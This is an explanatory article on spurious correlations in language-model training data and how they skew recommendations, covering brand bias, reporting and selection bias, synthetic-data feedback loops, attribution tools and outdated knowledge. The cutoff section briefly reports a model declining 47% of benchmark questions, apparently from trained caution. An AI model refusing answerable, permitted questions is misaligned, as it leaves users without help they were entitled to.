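# Spurious correlations in training data and why language models overweight them in recommendations

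## What a spurious correlation is and when a model gives it too much weight

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a feature and an answer, where the feature is not a good reason for the answer and the link may fail in new cases. Language models learn many such links from their training text, and some of them determine what the models recommend. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave a model lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand on each list was real, such as CeraVe or Paula's Choice, and the researchers had invented the other nine. A model that ignored the names would pick the real brand about one time in ten, but this model recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

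The brand name here is a spurious feature, meaning information in the input that only happened to go with the answer in training. Ingredients, price and the buyer's skin type are core features, the information that properly bears on the answer. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses a spurious correlation in place of the intended reasoning, such as "pick the name that turns up most in good reviews". The brand name is not wholly irrelevant, because a familiar brand has a track record and an invented one has none. This is one reason "too much weight" needs a more exact meaning than "any weight at all".

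A shortcut is hard to notice because it works as long as the correlation holds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts examples into groups, one for each combination of answer and spurious feature value. Minority examples are those where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. If they make up 5% of a test, a model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 95% overall and 0% on them. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

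The best-known example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to sums before German crowds in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed when he reached the correct number of taps. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

### How a language model arrives at a recommendation

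Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. This objective rewards any association that helps prediction. If "running shoe" and "Nike" often occur together, the model predicts better by raising the probability of "Nike" near "running shoe", whatever the shoes are like. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, usually requests paired with good replies, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher.

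Recommendations begin to take shape in pretraining, the first of these stages. A pretrained model cannot yet respond properly to a request for advice, but it can finish a sentence that gives advice. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested this way Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The pretrained copy continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. So the model had already learned different associations for fame and for advice from its training text.

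When a user asks the trained model for a recommendation, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and so for every brand, medicine or software package it could name. The surrounding software then draws from those probabilities or takes the highest, and the user sees only one pick or a few. Suppose a model gives one brand 40% and four rivals 15% each. If the software always takes the top option, every user hears about only the first brand. A unanimous result like the one for skincare therefore shows which option the model gives the highest probability, but not how far ahead of the others that option is.

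### Three yardsticks for too much weight

**Invariance.** The answer should not change when an irrelevant feature changes. Researchers check this with counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are the same except for one feature. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) calls these checks invariance tests and also describes sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should change the correct answer. A model needs to pass both, because one that recommended the same laptop to everyone would pass every invariance test even though it ignored each buyer's needs.

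The clearest failures occur when the options do not differ in merit. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose among four arbitrary identifiers shown in changing orders. One variant of Cohere's Command model picked the identifier "RV" in 47 of 48 usable responses, although it picked the first item on the list only ten times. Grok 3 picked the first identifier all 50 times. Neither the label nor the position carried any information about merit, so any consistent preference gave one of them too much weight.

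**Proportion.** Over many requests, a model should not pick an option more often than the option's quality or real-world frequency justifies. A single recommendation is hard to fault. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) counts advice as good if it breaks none of the buyer's hard limits, gets the facts about the product right and balances the buyer's softer wishes defensibly. A model should not recommend a five-seat car to a family that needs six seats for under $20,000. But if two minivans are suitable, either answer may be fine, and only the pattern over hundreds of families can reveal a tilt towards one maker.

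It is hard to choose what to compare the share with. Chu and Hou could use one in ten because they had made the products identical. Real products differ, and the obvious benchmarks give different results. Parikh found that language models mostly answer Nike when users ask for the name of a running shoe brand, but mostly answer Brooks when users ask for a recommendation. The models therefore recommend Brooks more often than its fame would predict. Judging whether they also recommend it more often than its quality warrants would require evidence about the shoes themselves, which Parikh's data do not provide.

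Human advice is an imperfect benchmark too. Hallak and colleagues compared seven models' picks with products mentioned in Reddit replies to the same requests for cars, laptops and headphones. The models' picks matched one of those products only 15 to 27% of the time. Model error could explain part of the gap, but so could Reddit users' fondness for familiar brands, or a reasonable disagreement about how much extra space is worth paying for.

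Evidence in the prompt should override learned associations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with the question of who is president of the United States. In 2022, the sensible answer without further context was "Joe Biden". If the prompt mentions the year 2019, the answer should be Donald Trump, and if it mentions the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer should be Josiah Bartlet. A model can reasonably have a default answer, but it gives that default too much weight if it keeps to it after the prompt has ruled it out.

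Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, describe a case in which a general association seems to have outweighed a specific clue. They asked a model which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one on a measure of how much two terms share the same Wikipedia articles. This is one case, and the overlap scores cannot prove what caused the error. Adve's own name also overlapped slightly more with the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the specific clue was already weak.

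Testing for override without introducing a new shortcut is hard. Hallak and colleagues offered four models five products at a time, one of which came from the community's replies. They first asked for the best product in general, then showed the user's request and asked for the best product for that user. In all 20 combinations of model and product type, the models chose the community's product more often when they saw the request. The experiment cannot show whether they were using the request or just avoiding popular products, because the other four products were popular. A rule that picked the least popular of the five, without reading the request, outscored every model.

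### A surname as a clue to nationality

A correlation can be informative on average and still mislead once better evidence is present. Surnames ending in "-kov" often go with Russian birthplaces, so Russia is a good guess if you know nothing else about a person. Wang and colleagues studied this kind of correlation by generating profiles of 20,000 fictional people and tying surnames to attributes such as the city of birth. The surname determined the attribute with an adjustable probability ρ, and otherwise they drew the attribute at random from all possible values.

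With K possible birthplaces, a guess from the surname alone is right with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces, that comes to 90.1%, and nobody who knows only the surname can do better. Now suppose the prompt adds that a Mr Petkov was born in Sofia and holds only a Bulgarian passport. The surname has nothing left to contribute:

P(nationality | surname, passport) = P(nationality | passport).

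A model that still shifts its answer towards Russia because of the surname is using a clue that the passport has made redundant. It will also make mistakes about the people for whom the passport mattered, those whose surname suggests a different country from their passport.

In the experiment, the models followed the surname rule more often as the correlation ρ rose when asked about people who had never appeared in the training data. Methods that treat low confidence as a sign of a made-up answer also got worse at catching these answers, because a strong correlation leads a model to give the same answer consistently, as it would if it knew the answer.

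### The dispute over the definition

All of this assumes that someone can tell a feature that is a good reason for an answer from one that merely occurs with it. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in tasks that test language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. Its example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which usually goes with praise but also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. In a proper test of understanding with two possible answers, both answers should therefore be equally likely given any single word.

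They also showed how easily real data breaks this rule. Imagine a person who collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source but throws away a negative review containing "amazing" with probability *r*. All the positive reviews with that word survive, and only a fraction 1 − *r* of the negative ones do, so the chance that a surviving "amazing" review is positive becomes

1/(2 − *r*).

At *r* = 0 this is one half, and at *r* = 0.5 it is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the skewed figure. Gardner and colleagues found many such skews in SNLI, a standard dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The skews carried over to a model trained on SNLI. When the researchers gave it single words, strongly skewed words raised the predicted probability of their usual label by 8 to 15 percentage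 points more than words with little skew did.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accepted much of this analysis but rejected the solution it suggests, balancing the data until the correlations vanish. Their first objection is that balancing single words is not enough. If a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, each word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Preventing that would require balancing pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on. But a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text contains no signal for a model to learn.

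The second objection matters more for recommendations. People leave most of what they mean unstated, and a reader fills the gaps with default assumptions, such as that "the president" means the current one or that people usually like presents. Removing every correlation would remove these defaults too. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on richer contexts, so that the models learn when a default fails, and let them abstain or ask a question when the context gives too little information. They acknowledge that balancing still removes some harmful correlations.

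Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguished two ideas that had been conflated in the argument. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the odds of the answer. The answer is invariant to a feature if changing that feature, with everything else fixed, doesn't change the correct answer. Suppose 75% of the pizza reviews in a dataset are positive and 75% of the sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, so the correct answer is invariant to the word. Eisenstein considers a correlation worth removing when the feature is informative but the correct answer is invariant to it.

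Conversely, in a dataset with carefully balanced negation, the word "not" may carry no information by itself, even though deleting it flips the meaning of a sentence. Counting words can show which ones are informative, but establishing invariance takes knowledge of the subject. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses the distinction as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct answer would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a case with a different answer would produce the answer in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a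 model should use it but never rely on it alone. The same is true of the budget in a request for a laptop, because changing the budget should often change the recommendation, but the budget alone isn't enough to choose a laptop. A test that required the recommendation to stay the same when the budget changed would therefore penalise good advice.

Eisenstein's position is the most workable of these for recommendations. Gardner and colleagues were describing how to test language understanding, and an adviser who refused to use any clue that was informative on its own would be useless. But somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant, and that depends on the purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found that only 12, or 4%, used the causal definition standard in statistics.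 The others objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was not something a human would use (18%), with some papers giving more than one reason.

### Two meanings of bias

The objection from harm uses the word "bias", which causes much confusion because it has two meanings. In statistics, bias is a systematic shift of a quantity to one side of its reference value, which a larger sample does not correct. The move from one half to 1/(2 − *r*) is bias in this sense, and so is a model's preference for the first item on a list. In everyday speech, bias means unfairness, such as treating someone worse because of their sex, their origin or the way they speak.

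Systematic shift and unfairness often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A constant preference for the label "RV" is a systematic shift that wrongs nobody. A guess about a person's job from their sex might match workforce statistics and still be unfair to that person. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who defend defaults in general, accordingly make an exception for social stereotypes. When a correlation ties a profession to gender or race, they see reason to stop models from learning it at all, and they do not object to balancing the data in those cases.

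## How training text comes to contain misleading correlations

Training text is what people chose to write and developers chose to collect, so it is not a random sample of the world. People write more about some things than others for reasons that have little to do with quality or truth, and a model that learns to predict their text also learns the correlations this creates. For instance, when a subject has changed, there can be more old text about it than new.

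### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the tendency to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common in Google Books as "yellow banana". They also asked people how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with the books. Objects that can be any colour, such as shirts, had a colour word in front of them in 20% of mentions, compared with 6% for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. The colour word that most often came before an object was the right one for only 44% of the single-colour objects, and the language models of the time did no better.

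Larger models mostly solved this problem. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to two much bigger models, GPT-3 and PaLM, with five worked examples in the prompt. The largest versions correctly named the typical colour of single-colour objects 82% and 81% of the time. Their answers were also closer to human judgments than to the phrase counts. A skew in neighbouring words therefore doesn't determine what a model will learn, because the model may be able to recover the right answer from other parts of the text.

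Larger datasets and models help less when writers almost always leave out the information a model needs. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train models on images and text together. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a very large web collection, describe where one thing is in relation to another, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Neither more data nor bigger models fixed the resulting weakness in spatial reasoning. More demanding instructions that asked for the missing information led annotators to mention counts and positions two to three times as often for the same photographs.

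Product reviews may have a similar gap. Someone whose washing machine works has little to write about, so text about washing machines could be a poor guide to how reliable they usually are, though none of these studies tested that.

### Unequal visibility

Famous things are written about more than their merits explain. To measure how much this affects a model, researchers need its training text, which most companies keep private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used it in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* to count how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, and used the answers to rank the entities.

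The larger model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would mean the same order, and Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.755 with the same counts. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that training frequency shapes the model's judgments more than real-world popularity does, but their figures support only a weaker claim because they reported no comparison of the judgments with the page views. They also picked the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent entities of each type from their sample, which makes a high overall correlation easier to get. The correlation was 0.509 among the frequent entities alone and 0.308 among the rare ones.

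Ranking entities by fame is a reasonable way to answer a question about popularity, but recommendations are different, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) predicts that if frequency in the training text were the only influence, recommendations would be even more concentrated on big brands than the brands' sizes are. But *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of popularity bias in six models. When the prompt named only a product category, the models often left out large, established brands, and they leaned towards premium brands for cordless drills and hiking jackets. This doesn't rule out an effect of text frequency, because enthusiasts, for example, may write more about an expensive jacket than about a cheap one that outsells it.

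In the skincare experiment in *Incumbent Advantage*, the model always chose the one real brand, but the real brands' dominance disappeared once the products differed in quality. Product details then explained 82% of the variation in the models' choices. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of how often a brand's name appears from the effect of everything else the model had learned about the brand. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that models favour frequent items when they recommend films and products, but it measured frequency in the recommendation datasets, not in the models' training text. The evidence that frequency in training text drives recommendations is therefore still indirect. A direct test would count how often each brand appears in an open model's training text and compare the counts with what that model recommends.

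### Selection of what gets written about

Selection can create a correlation between two unrelated things. In a hypothetical city with 400 restaurants, half have good food and half have a good view, and the two are independent, so 100 restaurants have both, 100 have only good food, 100 have only a good view, and 100 have neither. Critics write about a restaurant only if it has at least one of the two.

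| | Good view | No view |
|---|---|---|
| **Good food** | 100, reviewed | 100, reviewed |
| **Poor food** | 100, reviewed | 100, never reviewed |

Half of the 200 reviewed restaurants with good food have a view, as do all 100 of those with poor food. Good food and having a view therefore have a correlation of −0.5 in the reviews, although the correlation is zero in the city. A model that learned from the reviews would treat the lack of a view as a guarantee of good food, because every reviewed restaurant without a view has good food, but only half of the restaurants without a view in the city do.

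Statisticians call a common effect of two causes a collider. Getting a review is the collider here, and looking only at reviewed restaurants links its two causes. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, proposed that the same thing happens with gender and dates in text about people. Her causal diagram, reduced to the arrows that matter here, is:

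date or place → access to resources ← gender

access to resources → inclusion in the dataset

Women in earlier periods had less access to education, money and public life, and few people became notable enough for a Wikipedia biography without such access. As a result, women make up a larger share of the biographies of people from around 2000 than of people from around 1820, although they were about half the population at both times. A model trained on these biographies can learn to associate recent dates with "she".

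To test this, McMilin gave models sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and measured the probabilities they assigned to male and female words in the blank. She varied the year from 1801 to 2011 and averaged over 36 sentences for each year. Although nothing in the sentences indicated gender, the probability of female words rose with the year, with a correlation of 0.83 in BERT large and 0.76 in RoBERTa large, two widely used models of the time. Male words became only slightly less likely. When she replaced the years with 20 countries, female words also tended to be more likely for countries that ranked better on the World Economic Forum's gender gap ranking, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.72, respectively.

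McMilin calls this a dose-response relationship, a term from medicine, because the shift in pronouns grows as the date or place moves further along the scale. Comparing the two models adds some support. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. When McMilin put the names of Reddit forums into the sentences, ordered by their share of female commenters, the correlation for female words was 0.34 in RoBERTa and 0.05 in BERT. But some forum names have gendered associations of their own, and the two models differ in other ways. The results fit the diagram, but proving it would require a model trained on text without the selection.

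*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2024) extended the tests to larger models, up to GPT-3.5. Model size made little difference over a thousandfold range, while fine-tuning and preference training seemed to change the effect most. BART and the UL2 models, which learn from a mixture of prediction tasks, showed the smallest shifts. These models are now old, so the effects may differ in size in current ones.

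In the 2024 paper, McMilin also tested when such a link affects the answer. In a simulation, McMilin selected about 5% of the cases in a way that linked two independent variables. The link distorted predictions only when the input contained nothing that determined the answer. Language models behaved similarly. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the word "man" determines the pronoun, and adding a date barely changed the prediction. When "the patient" replaced "the man", the date affected the prediction. Comparing a model's predictions for the earliest and latest dates separated sentences that determined the pronoun from those that didn't, with an accuracy of about 84% in the two best models.

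Like the sentence about the patient, a vague request such as "Recommend a restaurant" gives a model few core features to work with, so the correlations it learned from its training text have more influence on its answer.

### Promotion, copied text and templates

Copying can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose 100 independent reviewers write about two brands of headphones and half prefer each. The maker of one brand then issues a press release praising its headphones, and 50 websites reprint it. The text now contains 100 endorsements of that brand and 50 of the other, so the promoted brand's share has risen from 50% to 67%, although the reviewers are still evenly split. Developers can remove exact duplicates before training, but reworded copies are harder to catch. Promotion can also be organised on a large scale. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*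 (2026) cites reports of coordinated campaigns of AI-written text on social media.

The smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning can contain correlations between a topic and a label. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reviews of shoes, films and restaurants. For 10 of the 12 topics they examined, such as food in restaurant reviews or music in film reviews, a large share of the reviews were positive. Models trained on the reviews learned to associate some of these topics with positive labels. They could then misclassify a complaint about a Thai steak as positive because reviews that mentioned food were usually positive, even if the words "Thai steak" had never appeared in training.

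Zhou and colleagues measured how far a model used a topic as a shortcut by how much more the topic helped it recognise positive reviews than negative ones. For music in film reviews, the difference was 12 percentage points. They then removed every example that went against the majority label for a topic. This raised the difference from 1 to 15 points for the colour of shoes but lowered it from 12 to 8 for music, so a stronger skew in the data does not always produce a stronger shortcut.

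Templates can create a misleading correlation between subject and phrasing. If a developer generates all the medical questions in a fine-tuning set from one sentence pattern and all the cooking questions from another, a model can fit the data equally well by linking medical answers to the subject or to the pattern. A medical question in the cooking pattern is then a minority example that is missing from the fine-tuning set.

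### AI-written text as training data

Models now write part of the text that later models learn from, so a bias in one model can enter the training data of the next. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether such bias grows with each generation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model complete biographies from their opening words and trained it on the results, repeating this cycle five times.

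They measured how much the model's success at identifying a person's profession differed between men and women in the same job. Their score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after the first round and to 19.4 after the fifth. Existing associations grew stronger, and the model became better at recognising female nurses than male ones and male professors than female ones. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the first round, so a developer watching only that test would have missed the early increase in the gap. By the fifth round, the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32%.

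The increase depended on how the model produced the text. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. The increase was smaller and less steady when each round started from a fresh copy of the model instead of continuing with the same one.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models over 20 generations on mixtures of human and AI-written text. A political lean could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the lean of the human text. In an experiment with tweets, the quality and diversity of the output hardly changed when a model wrote one sixteenth of the new text in each generation. Larger proportions did more damage, with the effect levelling off at about half. Text from one kind of website also had little influence on what the models wrote in the style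 of another, so feedback might distort product reviews, for example, while leaving encyclopedia articles mostly unaffected.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models typically exaggerate the biases in their data and that these biases compound from one generation to the next. It also describes another way a model's bias could get back into training data. In hiring experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its preferences almost exactly. If they carry those preferences into their writing, even text written by humans will contain the model's bias. The results of Kovač and colleagues are evidence against amplification being a general rule, but it clearly can happen.

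### Finding the source of a correlation

The simplest way to look for a suspicious link is to count how often two things occur together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares that count with what chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a) is the share of texts that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If a and b are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. In the restaurant example, two thirds of the reviewed restaurants have good food, two thirds have a view and one third have both. The ratio is 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4, so the PMI is negative. Across all the restaurants in the city, the PMI is zero. Someone who counts the reviews can therefore find the link, but can't tell from the counts that the critics' selection created it.

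Counting phrases in trillions of words requires a special index. Infini-gram, the search engine that Mozafari and colleagues used, sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so it can find any phrase without reading the whole corpus. Indexing OLMo's training text still took 16 large computers seven days. Counts of names can also be wrong, because a search for "US" meaning the United States can pick up the pronoun "us".

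*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses the same index but starts from a model's answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. The search covers 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. A user who reads in an OLMo answer that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a training document that contains the same words.

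An OLMoTrace match proves that the words were in the training data, but the tool's developers warn that it doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The lack of a match also doesn't prove that the model came up with the idea. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code was enough to stop OLMoTrace from tracing longer passages to their source. A recommendation that a model has put in its own words is hard to trace for the same reason.

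Influence functions try to estimate cause. They ask how the model's error on an answer q would change if developers removed a training text z and trained the model again. Retraining for every text would be far too expensive, so the method uses an approximation:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's prediction error, and ∇L is how that error changes as the model's internal settings change. H corrects for how sensitive the average training error is to each direction of change. Roughly, a training text scores highly if learning from it would make the answer more likely. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it too.

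Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates by retraining small models without all the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained on the full data had learned, then tested whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right pattern. The best figure was 30% for words such as "himself", where a keyword search scored 100%, and 35% for facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, influence functions often picked sentences that mentioned only Paris.

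Retraining without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and without many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy on facts well represented in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter probably missed some sentences, but the models also seem to have pieced facts together, or guessed them, from indirect evidence. A preference for a brand could likewise come from evidence too scattered for a developer to find and delete.

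Researchers also disagree about which tracing method to trust. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats influence-style methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method can give an incomplete picture, and that bad-faith actors could choose whichever method supports their claim.

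## How outdated text shapes current advice

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses this reform to test how language models handle a change in the facts. The province of Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City, but years of older address lists, news stories and encyclopedia articles still call it a province.

When a reform changes the correct answer to a question but most of the training text still gives the old one, the link between the question and the old answer behaves like a spurious correlation. The wording of the question is the spurious feature, the date is the core feature, and texts written after the reform are the minority examples. Unlike a biased review, the older texts were correct when people wrote them.

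A simple calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose people wrote about a fact at a steady rate for ten years before it changed and for one year after. A model that sees only the question *q* has to average over the years *d* in which the text could have appeared:

P(old | *q*) = Σ P(*d* | *q*) P(old | *q*, *d*).

Ten of the eleven years of text give the old answer, so its probability is 10/11, or 91%. That is the correct probability that a randomly chosen document contains the old answer, but it leads to bad advice because the user wants the current one. If the prompt gives a date after the change, only that year's term remains in the sum, and the probability of the old answer falls to zero. Without a date, it would take another nine years of text for the new answer to become as likely as the old one.

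A reform can prompt a lot of news coverage at once, while some writers go on copying the old answer for years. Writers rarely note when a statement will stop being true, and few go back to correct it. A model must therefore infer from indirect clues which texts describe the present.

### Old documents in new training data

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little or no training text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) distinguishes this from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that most closely matches what the model learned. One model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources, such as Wikipedia and the tax code.

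To find each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well the model predicted each version. RedPajama, an open model, predicted the versions from mid-2019 best, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023.

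Most of the outdated Wikipedia articles in the training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. New releases of the archive contain many old pages, and one from 2023 included versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Developers' filters for repeated text missed even copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia articles from other websites.

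Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, an earlier dataset, deliberately contained three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff in that month. When developers removed the duplicates and retrained the Pythia models, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because the extra recent copies were gone while older versions from the rest of the web remained. These models are now old, and developers may have since changed how they weight recent text.

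### Stated and detected cutoffs

Tests on later models still found gaps between the stated cutoff and the model's knowledge. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news events from 2021 to 2025. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates after which the average score dropped suddenly. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

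| Model | Cutoff stated by the company | Drops detected | Cutoff given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. The second drop is close to the model's stated cutoff, but its knowledge starts to decline almost two years earlier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs come from different training stages. For example, a company might finish the main pretraining on text up to early 2023 and then continue training on a smaller amount of newer text.

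Their own results give some reason to doubt this explanation. Twelve models from nine companies had their first drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same point. The cause could be something the models shared, such as the web data available for that period or the choice of questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period, so part of the first drop may reflect trained caution rather than missing knowledge.

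A model's stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that its advice is current up to that date, and models don't reliably warn users when their advice is outdated. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its biological limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. The model based its guidance on older, less protective US thresholds and didn't indicate that its information might be out of date.

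### Knowing about a change without using it

Llama could not have learned about the new lead limit, but Phan and Nguyen used the Vietnamese reform to study models that had learned about a change. They asked 67 models which provinces various old wards, the smallest administrative units, now belonged to. They counted a model as having learned about the reform if it answered correctly at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

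When the same question contained no hint about time, 14 of the 20 models named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a month after the reform raised that share to 100% for six of the 20, but only to 20% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The date doesn't reveal that anything has changed, so a model that improves must already have learned about the reform. This is close to the averaging calculation's prediction that the old answer dominates until a date rules it out.

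Newer models are improving. The four oldest of the 13 Claude models lacked information about the reform. The other nine had it, but without a hint, seven of them gave the new province alone at most 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so 51% and 52% of the time, respectively.

The position of the date matters too. A company can put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. Reasoning before answering did not solve this by itself. GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province 70% to 78% of the time. But when the date was in the question and the models reasoned first, seven of eight never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen added these tests after seeing their first results and ran most of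 them only once, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

The models' answers may have been sensible, because the question used an old address, with a district that no longer existed, and could be read as asking about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, which gives this explanation some support for those two models. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

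A date hint can also cause errors. It led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign some wards to a neighbouring province although their province had not changed, which lowered the models' accuracy on such wards by 18 to 21 percentage points. Models can also account for the reform in general but get its details wrong. A current postal address needs both the new province and the new ward. Four of the models that passed, including a DeepSeek model and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the correct new province for 68% to 84% of the wards in absorbed provinces, but the correct new ward for at most 4% of those whose ward name had changed.

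### Deprecated code

Software changes often. A function is deprecated when a library's maintainers advise against using it, usually because they have written a replacement. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a test of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38%. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's predicted function calls were deprecated. Both measurements are from older models, so they don't show how often current ones make this mistake.

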